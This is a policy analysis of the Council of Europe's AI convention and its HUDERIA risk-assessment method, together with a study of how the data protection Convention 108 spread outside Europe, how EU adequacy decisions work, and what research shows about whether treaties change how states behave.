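The AI convention has no equivalent of the Convention 108+ evaluation. Each party reports on its own activities to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Every party has a representative in the Conference, which can discuss problems, help settle disputes and recommend how to interpret the treaty. Its recommendations are not binding, although parties should take them into account in good faith. Article 23, which sets out the Conference's functions, gives it no express power to inspect a country or to rule that a party has broken the treaty.

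The Conference also has no fixed timetable. The Secretary General convenes it when necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks for a meeting. The Conference must adopt its rules within twelve months of the convention's entry into force, and these will set the format of the national reports.

The convention would be difficult to amend, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. As with invitations, each new member adds a possible veto. The drafters expected to make major changes through protocols, which would bind only the parties that ratified them.

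Article 25 is the only provision that directly addresses spreading the convention's rules. It encourages parties to help outside states act consistently with the convention and join it. This help need not be financial. Parties should also include outside states in exchanges of information where appropriate. A government could therefore adopt some of the convention's practices long before it was invited to join, or without ever seeking an invitation.

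### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe has produced a method, known as HUDERIA, for the kind of risk assessment that Article 16 calls for. It assesses risks and impacts from the point of view of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. Public bodies and companies can both use the method.

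HUDERIA has four elements, which the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* describes. Suppose that a ministry wants an AI system to select benefit claims for fraud checks:

1. In a **context-based risk analysis**, the ministry describes the system and the people it will affect, then looks for conditions that make harm more likely, such as past discrimination in the data. It estimates how serious, widespread, reversible and probable each harm is. A payment that arrives late can be put right, but an eviction may be much harder to reverse. The ministry then decides how much further analysis the system needs.

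2. In a **stakeholder engagement process**, it consults the people whom the system may affect, including claimants.

3. In a **risk and impact assessment**, it examines the likely harms in more detail.

4. In a **mitigation plan**, it sets out what it will do about them. It might have a member of staff review each case before stopping a payment, for example, and give claimants a way to complain.

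The Committee of Ministers approved the general method in February 2025 and the detailed materials for the first element a year later. In June 2025, the Council of Europe launched an academy and an online platform to help put the method into practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment*.

HUDERIA is voluntary. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) states that it has no legal effect and is not an aid to interpreting the convention. A party can use all of it, part of it or another method, as long as it meets the requirements of Article 16. A state outside the convention can use it too, so if a ministry there adopted it, that would show that the Council of Europe's ideas had spread without accession.

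### Two readings of the flexibility

Supporters of the AI convention's approach can argue that flexibility makes a worldwide treaty possible. Some countries regulate technology through a single detailed law, while others rely on courts or specialised agencies. A text that prescribed one model would exclude many of them, as well as countries that do not yet have an AI law. The convention's duties also become stricter as the risks increase, so a small country with few high-risk systems would not need a large new bureaucracy.

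The text supports this view. A state that has no risk management, documentation or complaints procedure for the AI systems its public authorities use would have to create them to comply, and give an oversight body the resources to do its job. It could not opt out of these duties through a reservation unless it is a federal state. In that case, the treaty would still bind the central government, but the government could let its states or provinces handle matters within their powers, while encouraging them to act.

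Much of the AI convention's flexibility also comes from its explanatory report rather than its articles. According to the Council of Europe, the report on Convention 108+ is part of the context for interpreting that treaty because the Committee of Ministers endorsed it. The AI convention's report has no such authority, so the Conference of the Parties could recommend a stricter reading.

Critics can reply that the same provisions let a state join without changing anything. A country might already have a data protection law, an ombudsman and courts that hear complaints against the government. It could name the ombudsman as its oversight body, decide that few of its systems significantly affect human rights, and count a voluntary code as its measures for private companies. It could join without any expert having checked its law, and two years later it would write its own report on these arrangements.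 The explanatory report also states that the convention is not intended to create new human rights obligations.

The critics' argument is stronger for private companies than for public authorities. A country that joined in this way might still have to improve how its ministries document and assess AI systems, because Articles 14 and 16 are fairly specific about both. But it could leave private developers, the main source of the most capable models, under voluntary rules. The AI convention could therefore spread some of its general duties to new members while requiring almost nothing new on frontier AI.

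The national reports may show which reading is more accurate. If the Conference requires each party to list the laws, budgets and procedures it changed to comply, other governments can see whether joining had any effect. But if parties only have to describe the rules they already had, a country that changed nothing could file a report much like any other.

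## Who joined the data protection convention from outside Europe

Eight states from outside Europe have joined Convention 108, five of them in Africa and three in Latin America. Uruguay was the first, in April 2013, and Morocco the last, in May 2019.

The Council of Europe has been able to invite non-member states to join the 1981 convention since it entered into force in 1985, but it made little use of this power for more than two decades. Colin Bennett, a Canadian political scientist, writes in *The Globalization of Convention 108* that the convention was not actively promoted to non-European states until 2008.

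### Eight accessions in six years

| State | Year of the expert committee's file | Joined Convention 108 | Convention 108+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | 2011 | April 2013 | Ratified August 2021 |
| Mauritius | 2014 | 2016 | Ratified September 2020 |
| Senegal | 2015 | August 2016 | Not signed |
| Tunisia | 2015 | July 2017 | Signed May 2019 |
| Cabo Verde | 2016 | June 2018 | Signed June 2023 |
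| Mexico | 2017 | June 2018 | Not signed |
| Argentina | 2017 | February 2019 | Ratified April 2023 |
| Morocco | 2012 | May 2019 | Not signed |

Most of these states joined within about two years of the committee's opinion on their law, but Morocco took about seven. Its file is the second oldest, yet it did not accede until 28 May 2019, according to *Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, a record kept by the European criminal law journal eucrim.

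Senegal was the 50th state to join the convention, after Uruguay, Mauritius and all 47 states that were then members of the Council of Europe, according to the Council's *Senegal becomes the 50th state to accede to the Data Protection Convention* (2016). Five more states have since joined, and the total is now 55. Russia is still a party, although the Council expelled it in March 2022, because leaving the organisation does not end a state's membership of a convention that is open to outsiders. The 55 parties are therefore the Council's 46 members, Russia and eight states from outside the Council that chose to join.

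European powers once ruled all eight non-European members as colonies or protectorates, and most of the eight still use French, Spanish or Portuguese in government. These ties are roughly what acculturation predicts. Access to the EU market could also have been a reason to join, because Morocco and Tunisia sell much of their exports to Europe.

### Nobody since 2019

Between April 2013 and May 2019, a new state from outside Europe joined about every nine months. None has joined in the seven and a half years since. The Council of Europe's *Parties* lists only nine committee opinions on accession requests, covering the eight states that joined and Burkina Faso, and the newest files date from 2017. The committee gives an opinion on every request, so no new applicant appears to have reached that stage in nine years. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists no accession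 to Convention 108 in September or in the later monthly lists up to 9 November.

Burkina Faso was invited to join but never did. It had a data protection law from 2004 and, from 2007, the first working data protection authority in French-speaking sub-Saharan Africa, according to Data Protection Africa's *Burkina Faso*. The government's letter asking to join reached Strasbourg on 17 November 2016, and the committee finished its *Opinion on the request for accession by Burkina Faso* (2017) on 7 February. The Committee of Ministers agreed to the request at its meeting of 22–23 March, about four months after the letter arrived, according to the Council of Europe's *Congratulations Burkina Faso for being invited to accede to Convention 108* (2017).

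According to a presentation for UNCTAD (2018), the UN's trade and development body, a technical committee had examined Burkina Faso's 2004 law and proposed changes to bring it into line with the convention. A Data Protection Africa profile written during Roch Marc Christian Kaboré's presidency reported that officials had drafted a revised law but parliament had not yet passed it. The invitation to join lapsed in March 2022, two months after the army overthrew Kaboré. Burkina Faso could apply again, but it would now have to accept Convention 108+ as well.

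That higher standard is one likely reason accessions stopped. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, argued in *How far can Convention 108+ 'globalise'?* (2020) that Convention 108+ sets a standard roughly midway between the original convention and the EU's GDPR. All eight states had applied before October 2018, when the requirement to accept both texts took effect. Morocco, like Argentina, joined later without accepting Convention 108+, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* still shows no Moroccan signature. Both states already held invitations, which may be why the requirement did not stop them.

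But applications had largely stopped before the rule took effect. Governments may have expected the stricter text and held back, or the Council of Europe may have run out of willing states. The monitoring charge began in 2022, too late to have started the decline, though it may discourage applicants now.

Some governments take part without joining. Ecuador, Colombia and the network of African data protection authorities asked to become observers on the convention's committee, according to the Council of Europe's *Memorandum prepared by the Secretariat on requests for observer status* (2025). In June 2026 the committee granted observer status to Kazakhstan and heard reports from Brazil, Ecuador and the Philippines, according to the Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026). Observers take on none of the convention's obligations but learn how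 the parties interpret it. The secretariat expected the African network to make the committee's work available to all its members, most of which are in countries that have not joined.

### How large a share eight states are

The eight countries that joined make up about 5 percent of the 147 United Nations members that do not belong to the Council of Europe. That percentage is a harsh measure, because a country without a data protection law could not have joined.

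Greenleaf counted 137 countries with data protection laws in November 2019, in *The prospects for Asian accessions to data protection Convention 108+* (2019). These include all 47 members of the Council of Europe, since the convention requires a law. Of the other 90, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan cannot join on their own. The eight that have joined are therefore about one in eleven of the outside countries that had a law and could apply. The share must have fallen since, because no others have joined and more countries have passed laws, including Ecuador in 2021.

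These counts are a poor measure of the convention's influence. They give Cabo Verde the same weight as Mexico, which has more than 200 times as many people. They include Uruguay as a success, although the EU had approved its data protection law before it joined. They leave out Burkina Faso, even though its application led experts to propose changes to its law. They also don't distinguish states that enforce their laws from states that don't.

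None of the eight countries that joined from outside Europe is home to a developer of the most capable AI models. Mexico and Argentina are the only large economies among them. The United States, China, India, Japan and Brazil have not joined.

### The slow move to Convention 108+

Moldova became the 34th state to ratify the 2018 protocol on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). Four more ratifications would bring Convention 108+ into force.

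Ratification of the protocol has slowed sharply. By the end of 2023, 31 states had ratified it. None did in 2024, Greece and Monaco did in March 2025, and only Moldova has in 2026. At this pace, the 38th ratification will come in about 2030. Mauritius signed and ratified on the same day in September 2020, so it has waited more than six years for the protocol to take effect.

Outside states have been slower than members to ratify the protocol. Three of the eight have done so, compared with 31 of the 46 members of the Council of Europe. The protocol would enter into force if four of the other five ratified it. But the Dutch Treaty Database lists nine members that have signed without ratifying, including the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. These are rich countries with experienced regulators, so a lack of money or expertise cannot fully explain the delay.

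### A forecast for Asia

No Asian state outside the Council of Europe has joined Convention 108. At a conference in Strasbourg on 19 November 2019, Greenleaf assessed the obstacles to accession for 25 Asian jurisdictions and found ten possible candidates. He thought an outsider should make this assessment in public because officials would find it diplomatically awkward.

| Main obstacle in 2019 | Jurisdictions | Possible candidates |
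|---|---|---|
| Not a state under UN practice | Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan | None |
| Not a democracy | China, Vietnam | None |
| Law covers only the private sector | India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore | India, Indonesia, Malaysia |
| No independent authority, or none for the public sector | Bhutan, Japan, Nepal | Japan |
| Law needs closer assessment and amendment | Philippines, South Korea, Thailand | All three |
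| Only a bill | Pakistan, Sri Lanka | Sri Lanka |
| Neither a law nor a bill | Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, North Korea, Timor-Leste | Bangladesh, Timor-Leste |

Several countries faced more than one obstacle. Singapore's authority, for example, was part of a government agency that could give it instructions, but Convention 108+ requires complete independence. Greenleaf inferred the democracy condition from the convention's provisions on exceptions, which assume that parties are democratic societies, and from its explanatory report. The convention does not state this condition as a rule for joining.

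Greenleaf checked the laws themselves against 20 principles. Ten were standards that European law had developed by the 1990s, such as limits on exporting data. The other ten were more recent, such as a duty to design systems with privacy in mind. Across 14 Asian laws, the average was about six of the older principles and two of the newer ones. Thailand had 13 of the 20, South Korea at least 12 and the Philippines seven. Greenleaf considered South Korea the best prospect if it passed bills then before its parliament, but noted that neither South Korea nor Thailand had said it wanted to join.

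Seven years later, none of the ten has joined, and the committee has not given an opinion on any of them. The Philippines has come closest, as an observer. In 2020 Greenleaf described the convention's spread outside Europe as steady, but the last accession from outside Europe had happened a year earlier.

This does not show that his assessment was wrong, because he asked which countries could join, not which would. It does suggest that legal obstacles were only part of the problem. Indonesia passed a comprehensive data protection law in 2022 and India passed one in 2023, as he had hoped, though the regulator in either country might not be independent enough. If Asian governments had been held back mainly by the lack of a suitable law, at least one would probably have applied by now.

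Greenleaf also pointed to Asia's lack of regional institutions. European states share courts and legislatures that push their privacy laws in the same direction, but Asia has neither. Only five of the 25 jurisdictions allowed individuals to take complaints to the UN under its main treaty on civil and political rights. An Asian government therefore has fewer peers who expect it to join.

### Why Canada has stayed out

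Canada is a better test of whether able states want to join. Greenleaf named it in 2018 as one of six countries that met all the criteria and already had an EU adequacy decision. Of the six, Argentina and Uruguay are now parties, while Canada, Israel, Japan and New Zealand are not. (By 2019 he had found a gap in Japan's public sector.)

Bennett argued in *Why Canada Should Accede to Convention 108* that membership could help Canada keep its 2002 adequacy decision, which the EU was due to reassess against a tougher standard. Membership would also let data flow freely in both directions between Canada and some 20 European countries outside the EU, as well as parties such as Mexico. Countries that restrict data exports often draw up lists of approved destinations, and shared membership would spare them that politically sensitive work. Bennett also thought the convention could help Canada defend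 its limits on data exports if a trading partner challenged them under the North American trade agreement.

Bennett's argument about domestic law is more unusual. The EU's adequacy decision covers only the part of the commercial sector that federal law regulates. Only Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec had their own laws for private companies under provincial control. Bennett argued that if Canada joined as a whole, the protected area would also cover the public sector and the provinces. One objection is that the federal government might be unable to promise seamless coverage on the provinces' behalf. Bennett replied that the convention sets out principles and does not require a single statute, so the committee could assess several laws together.

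Canada has not applied, though it is familiar with the Council of Europe, having belonged to its cybercrime convention since 2015. One reason may be that most of the benefits Bennett lists are improvements on something Canada already has. It receives data from the EU, and it takes part in a voluntary privacy scheme run by APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, although Bennett considered that scheme disappointing. In Barrett's terms, the benefit reserved for members is small, while joining would mean difficult negotiations with the provinces.

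### The complaint that outsiders had no say

*Towards One Global Privacy Law*, an article by the Data Privacy Foundation, instead argues that countries may be reluctant to join the convention because its drafters gave too little consideration to non-European views. The foundation was formed in 2017 to align privacy laws in the Asia-Pacific. At the time of the article, the only non-European members were Mauritius, Senegal, Tunisia and Uruguay, which the foundation dismissed as "not major economies". It also objected to governments copying European law to protect their trade: "Conviction, not commerce, should be the only valid reason". The foundation wanted Asia-Pacific countries to agree on a common baseline among themselves before aligning with Europe.

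The foundation was right that Asia-Pacific states would not join. Its point about major economies is weaker now that Mexico and Argentina have joined. The lack of a say in the drafting cannot be decisive by itself, because eight states from outside Europe have joined a text written largely by and for Europeans.

Six non-European states were already parties to the original convention when Convention 108+ opened for signature in October 2018, which allows a rough test of the complaint. Of these, only Uruguay and Mauritius have ratified Convention 108+. But five of the six had joined in 2016 or later, when the drafting was well advanced, so most of them had little chance to shape the text.

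## What statistical studies show about EU adequacy and treaty membership

Convention 108 has eight outside members, too few for a statistical study of why states join or how membership affects them. Researchers have more data on the EU's adequacy decisions, which may be the main benefit outside states hope to gain by joining the convention. Researchers also have decades of records on how states behave under human rights, monetary and environmental treaties, many of which have well over a hundred members.

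### How the EU finds a country adequate

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts exports of personal data. If a French retailer wants a call centre in Dakar to handle its customers' records, it normally has to sign contract terms approved in advance by the European Commission and assess the legal risks in Senegal. If the Commission had found Senegal's data protection adequate, the retailer could send the records as freely as it sends them to Germany. The Commission's *Adequacy decisions* describes such transfers as equivalent to transfers within the EU.

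Article 45 of the GDPR sets the test for adequacy. The Commission must examine the country's laws and how it applies them, including the access that police and intelligence agencies have to personal data and the remedies open to individuals. It must also check that the country has an effective independent supervisory authority and consider the country's international commitments, particularly on data protection. Protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's in effect, but the country's laws need not use the same wording.

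Rijo (2026), in *Explaining data adequacy*, sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. The Commission publishes a draft decision.
2. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national supervisory authorities, gives a non-binding opinion.
3. Representatives of the EU's member states vote on the draft.
4. The Commission adopts the decision.

Brazil went through these steps in under five months. The Commission asked for the Board's opinion on 5 September 2025, received it on 4 November and adopted its decision on 26 January 2026. Brazil adopted a matching decision about the EU a day later, as Kanstinger's *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (2026) reports. The EDPB's *111th Plenary meeting* (2025) reports that the Board had noted the close alignment between Brazilian and EU law. The talks before a draft can take much longer. Kenya's began in 2024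 and ended only in November 2026, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026).

The Commission must review each adequacy decision at least every four years. If a country's protection deteriorates, the Commission can amend, suspend or repeal the decision, and it must then consult the country about how to remedy the problem. In January 2024 it reported that all eleven decisions it had made under the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR remained justified. The EDPB (2024) did not dispute this but thought the Commission could have described parts of its assessment in more detail.

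The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter, striking down two successive adequacy decisions for the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. In the 2020 case, known as Schrems II, it found that American surveillance powers were disproportionate and that Europeans had too little redress. The current American decision dates from 2023 and covers only companies that certify they follow a set of privacy principles.

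The GDPR also links adequacy to Convention 108. Under Recital 105, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the Commission should consider a country's obligations under multilateral systems and how well it carries them out. In particular, accession to Convention 108 and its 2001 protocol "should be taken into account" (privacy-regulation.eu, *Recital 105 EU GDPR*). A recital helps to interpret a law but does not create obligations by itself, and this one does not specify how much accession should count.

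EU officials have described the link more strongly. At two conferences in Strasbourg in June 2016, EU representatives called accession to Convention 108 "a key element in our assessment of adequacy", according to Greenleaf's *Renewing data protection Convention 108* (2016). Greenleaf agreed that accession strongly assisted a country seeking an adequacy decision. He disclosed that the Council of Europe had funded his attendance.

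### Adequacy without membership, and membership without adequacy

The table below covers states outside the Council of Europe, except Russia. The years are those of the EU's decisions.

| | Party to Convention 108 | Not a party |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate** | Argentina (2003), Uruguay (2012) | Canada (2001), Israel (2011), New Zealand (2012), Japan (2019), South Korea (2021), United States (2023, certified companies only), Brazil (2026) |
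| **Not adequate** | Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Senegal, Tunisia | 131 other UN members, including Kenya |

Six states joined Convention 108 without an EU adequacy decision, and none has received one since, although all have been members for at least seven years. The EU has found seven states adequate without their joining the convention. Accession is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for adequacy.

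In the table, the EU has found two of eight treaty members adequate, compared with seven of 138 non-members. Accession cannot have helped either member, because both had their decisions before they joined. Argentina's decision was more than fifteen years old when it joined. Uruguay's came less than a year before accession but after its invitation to join, so the invitation may have helped.

Six cases are too few to show whether membership gives a small advantage. In late 2019, roughly 75 outside states had a data protection law but had neither joined the treaty nor received an EU adequacy decision. The EU has since found two of them adequate, South Korea and Brazil, or about 3 percent. If the six members had the same chance, the probability that none would succeed is about 85 percent, and if membership doubled their chance, it would still be about 72 percent. A large advantage is much less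 likely, because if membership had given each state a 50 percent chance, the probability of six failures would be under 2 percent. These calculations assume that all six wanted a decision, and some may never have asked for one.

Brazil's case suggests that a state can get some credit from Convention 108 without joining it. Mondaq's *Recent developments mark a new era in Brazil's digital landscape* describes the Commission's assessment of Brazil and lists the country's observer status on the Convention 108 committee among its international commitments.

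Kenya may soon be another example. The European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue*, published on 24 November 2026, announced that technical negotiations had ended positively and that both sides would now begin the formal process to adopt decisions. Kenya would be the first African country with a mutual adequacy arrangement, before any of the five African members of Convention 108.

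Members may fail to qualify because adequacy is harder to achieve than accession. In 2016 Greenleaf thought that the original convention required roughly what the EU then required for adequacy, but the GDPR has since replaced the 1995 directive. Greenleaf counted nine GDPR requirements that the modernised convention does not explicitly include, among them a right to erasure, a right to move data between services and fines based on a company's worldwide turnover. A country can be adequate without copying all nine. But since the American cases, the Commission has to look closely at surveillance, so a country with a good data protection law could fail because of its intelligence agencies.

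Trade is another possible explanation. Since 2019, the EU has found Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, the United States and Brazil adequate, all of them large economies. The six members without adequacy mostly have small economies, although Mexico is an exception. Either way, a government that wants adequacy has little reason to join Convention 108 first. This cannot explain why applications stopped after 2017, when several accessions were still under way, but it may help explain why they have not resumed.

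### How far European standards had already spread

Greenleaf measured European influence by counting how many of ten European privacy principles each non-European law contained. These principles distinguish the 1995 directive and Convention 108 with its 2001 protocol from the less demanding privacy guidelines that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1980. In 2011 the average was about seven.

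No state outside Europe had joined Convention 108 at that time, so European standards had entered many non-European laws without accession. Governments may still have used the convention as a model without joining it.

By June 2016, 111 countries had data privacy laws, 57 of them outside Europe. About half of those 57 laws were stronger, revised versions, many from after 2010. Greenleaf thought the average law had moved closer to European standards since 2011, but he called this an unsystematic observation. His later scores for Asian laws suggest that the GDPR's innovations had spread much less far by 2019.

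These scores measure what a law contains, so a country with an excellent law and no working regulator would score highly. They also cannot show why a government chose European rules, which scholars of the Brussels Effect have explained in different ways.

Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor who named the Brussels effect, attributes it to market forces. A company that sells in the EU has to follow EU rules there. If running two versions of a product is expensive, the company may follow those rules everywhere, even where no law requires it. It then has a reason to ask its own government for similar rules, so that local competitors face the same costs. This mechanism requires a large market and a regulator willing to set strict rules, and it works best when companies cannot easily separate their European business from the rest.

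The law professor Paul Schwartz attributes the EU's influence on privacy to cultural processes that have shaped how people around the world think about privacy rights. Róisín Costello, who teaches law at Dublin City University, argues in *Does the European Union Set or Export Data Privacy Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, that the EU is exporting rights as well as rules. Her example is Schrems II, in which the Court of Justice measured American surveillance law against the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights. She considers this risky because rights develop out of a particular society's history, and other countries may adopt European assumptions without noticing.

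Countries such as Morocco and Tunisia have both commercial and cultural ties to Europe, so either could explain their laws. Countries with only one kind of tie are more useful test cases.

Adequacy is more direct than either mechanism, because the EU negotiates with a government and can withhold its decision until that government makes changes, but the changes can be narrow. Japan had to adopt supplementary rules before the EU would find it adequate, and those rules give additional protection only to personal data that arrives from the EU.

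### What adequacy is worth

Ferracane, Hoekman, van der Marel and Santi (2023), in *Digital trade, data protection and EU adequacy decisions*, estimated the effect of adequacy on trade with a gravity model, the standard way to study trade between pairs of countries. The model predicts how much two countries should trade from the size of their economies and obstacles such as distance. The researchers could then measure whether countries traded more after an adequacy decision than the model would predict without one.

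One study of EU adequacy found that digital trade rose by up to 14 percent, equivalent to a cut in trade costs of up to 9 percent. Countries that the EU had found adequate also traded more with one another, which the researchers called a club effect.

These figures are hard to interpret mainly because the EU does not choose countries at random. It may open talks with a country because that country's digital trade with the EU is already growing, in which case some of the growth would have happened anyway. Only a small number of countries have adequacy decisions, so a few large partners can also strongly influence the result.

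Even if the estimate is accurate, the gain comes from adequacy and not from Convention 108.

### The objection that copied rules burden poorer countries

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the American technology policy think tank ITIF, published *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* in January 2026. The paper argues that the spread of EU rules is closer to coercion than to persuasion. The EU can restrict data flows to any country it has not found adequate, it alone decides which countries qualify, and poorer governments have no part in writing the rules.

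When ITIF published its paper, Argentina and Uruguay were the only countries in the Global South with an EU adequacy decision. India, Kenya and South Africa had adopted European-style data protection laws without getting one. According to ITIF, governments in this position pay for these laws without receiving their main benefit.

ITIF also argues that European-style laws require institutions that poor countries cannot afford. Kenya's regulator reported that it lacked 76 percent of the resources it needed under a plan for 2022 to 2025. Egypt passed a data protection law in 2020 and still had no regulator in 2022. Cabo Verde's regulator authorised more than 1,300 international transfers in 2022 but fined nobody. ITIF concludes that such laws add paperwork to data flows that would have happened anyway.

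Another part of the argument is that compliance favours large foreign companies. After Brazil adopted GDPR-style rules, the number of Western companies selling privacy technology there rose from none to 17 by 2021, compared with four Brazilian ones. ITIF recommends looser regional arrangements, such as APEC's voluntary schemes.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. ITIF cites estimates that restrictions on data flows reduced output by 9.1 percent in South Africa and 7.8 percent in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018. But the GDPR applied only from May 2018, and Indonesia did not pass its comprehensive data protection law until 2022. The estimates mainly concern other restrictions, such as requirements to store data within the country. The GDPR makes it harder to export data but does not generally require local storage.

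The paper also relies on figures from companies that have an interest in lighter regulation, such as Meta's estimate of what the metaverse could add to Indonesia's economy and a forecast from Amazon's cloud business of its own contribution to Malaysia's.

Supporters of European-style laws can reply that the costs to companies are only part of the calculation. None of the estimates above values what people gain when a bank or ministry has to correct a false record. ITIF relies on the finding that adequacy increases trade, so part of its complaint is that the EU grants too few adequacy decisions. Brazil's decision, issued in the same month as the paper, and the progress with Kenya weaken that complaint.

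The shortage of money and staff is harder to address. It fits the managerial school's account of why states fall short of their treaties, and it would affect AI rules as well, because overseeing AI systems requires expertise that is scarcer and more expensive. A treaty could set lower requirements for poorer members or fund their regulators. Convention 108 is less demanding than the GDPR, but as the table shows, it has not yet led any poorer member to adequacy.

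### Why treaty members behave better

Whether joining a treaty changes a government's conduct is a separate question, and the selection effect makes it hard to answer. Suppose 40 of 100 states would follow a rule without any treaty and 60 would not. If 30 of the 40 and 10 of the 60 join a treaty and no state changes its behaviour, 75% of members will follow the rule, compared with 17% of non-members.

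| | Follow the rule | Break the rule | Share that follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 members | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 60 non-members | 10 | 50 | 17% |

Members are more than four times as likely as non-members to follow the rule, but the treaty has had no effect. Researchers therefore need to estimate what the members would have done without joining.

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Oona Hathaway (2002) examined the records of 166 countries over nearly four decades on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the political representation of women. States that had ratified treaties on these subjects generally had better records than those that had not. Once she controlled for factors such as wealth, democracy and war, however, ratification was not associated with better practice and was often associated with worse.

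Hathaway suggested that, because few human rights treaties are effectively monitored or enforced, a government can ratify one to express support for its values and face few consequences if it doesn't comply. The praise the government receives may then reduce the pressure on it to change. She did not conclude that treaties directly cause abuse.

Statistical controls of this kind can account only for what researchers have measured. For example, a government facing growing criticism for torture might ratify a treaty to quieten its critics, and the treaty would then appear to make torture worse. The ratings can also be misleading. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that monitors had come to look harder for abuses and to count more acts as abuse. When he adjusted for this, states that had ratified the UN convention against torture had better records,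 not worse ones.

### Whether treaties constrain or screen

The clearest dispute about selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, which commits states that accept it not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that states that had accepted the article were much less likely to impose such restrictions.

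Jana von Stein (2005) replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that the IMF had encouraged governments to accept Article VIII only when they were unlikely to need restrictions. Acceptance would then indicate that a state was ready to comply, rather than cause it to comply.

She modeled a state's decision to accept the commitment together with its later decision on whether to restrict payments. After accounting for hidden factors that influence both decisions, such as a government's determination to keep its economy open, she found that the legal commitment did little to constrain states.

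In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins defended the original finding. They matched each state that accepted the obligation with a similar state that did not, and still found that the commitment reduced restrictions.

The studies disagree because they rely on different assumptions. Matching makes states comparable on wealth, trade and other recorded characteristics, but matched states may still have different intentions. Von Stein's method addresses these hidden intentions, but its results depend on assumptions about how they are distributed, which nobody can check directly.

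Von Stein's argument applies strongly to Convention 108, where the expert committee screens every applicant. A comparison of members and non-members would mostly show the effect of that screening. A fairer study would also include applicants that failed or gave up, such as Burkina Faso.

### Courts and campaigners

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons argued that governments seldom enforce human rights treaties against one another, so any effect has to come from inside the country. Ratification can put a subject on the national agenda, since the government has to decide whether to carry out what it has promised. It can also give lawyers a rule to use in court and strengthen campaigners, who can accuse the government of breaking its word.

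Simmons predicts that treaties will matter most in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. People in stable democracies already have most of the rights a treaty contains, while in stable autocracies courts are not independent and organising is dangerous. In the countries between them, people have both a reason to demand rights and some chance of obtaining them. She found evidence for this pattern, including on torture and fair trials.

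To deal with selection, Simmons looked for influences on ratification that should not affect conduct in any other way. One was how hard a country's constitution makes it to ratify a treaty. If a government stays out mainly because its legislature has to approve the treaty by a large majority, its absence is weak evidence of its intentions. Another was how many other states in the region had ratified, which is more doubtful because regional pressure to ratify might also lead a government to behave better.

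If Simmons is right, open accession could make a difference in a country such as Tunisia, which was a new democracy when it joined Convention 108 in 2017, and less of one in Uruguay, where institutions were already strong. But data protection may attract fewer campaigners than torture does, and people often do not know that an organisation has misused their data. Similarly, someone refused a loan or a benefit may never learn that an AI system influenced the decision.

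### What a review of 224 studies found

Steven Hoffman and colleagues collected 224 studies of the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones in a meta-analysis, which estimates an overall effect from many studies (*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, PNAS, 2022). The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime matters, security, trade and finance.

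Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The researchers concluded that treaties in the other fields had mostly failed to achieve what their drafters wanted. Treaties that worked did so more through socialisation and changing norms than through long-term legal processes.

Hoffman and colleagues also compared the features negotiators can choose to include in a treaty. Of these, only enforcement mechanisms showed the potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective, which supports Downs and colleagues against the managerial school.

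The review handles selection by giving more weight to studies with stronger designs, so it is limited by those studies' methods and cannot remove a bias that many of them share. The finding on enforcement also has a selection problem, because negotiators do not add enforcement to treaties at random. States may accept enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case the treaty would have worked without it. An average can also hide successful treaties in fields where most treaties fail.

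Neither data protection nor AI fits neatly into the review's categories. Convention 108 is a human rights treaty, but its rule on data flows gives it some features of a trade agreement. The bodies that will oversee Convention 108+ and the AI convention can recommend changes but not impose them. On this evidence, the AI convention resembles treaties that have usually had little effect.

The EU provides some of the enforcement that Convention 108 lacks, because the Commission can suspend a country's adequacy decision, which makes it harder for European companies to send data there. Of the convention's eight outside members, only Argentina and Uruguay have adequacy decisions that the Commission could suspend.

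## What the acceding states changed in law and practice

Only eight states from outside the Council of Europe have joined Convention 108, which is too few for statistical analysis, so their cases are best examined individually. Two made their main reforms before joining and two afterwards, while three made no clear change. The eighth, Mexico, improved its law before joining but closed its independent data protection authority in 2025.

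| State | Law when it joined | Main change | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | 2008 | Had a law and a regulator before applying, and added new duties for organisations in 2018 | Reform before entry, with more after |
| Argentina | 2000 | Made its authority independent | Reform before entry |
| Mauritius | 2004 | Passed a new law in 2017 | Reform after entry |
| Cabo Verde | 2001 | Amended its law in 2021 | Reform after entry |
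| Tunisia | 2004 | Promised a new law in 2016 but had not passed it five years later | No visible change in law |
| Morocco | 2009 | None clearly linked to joining | No visible change |
| Senegal | 2008 | None clearly linked to joining | No visible change |
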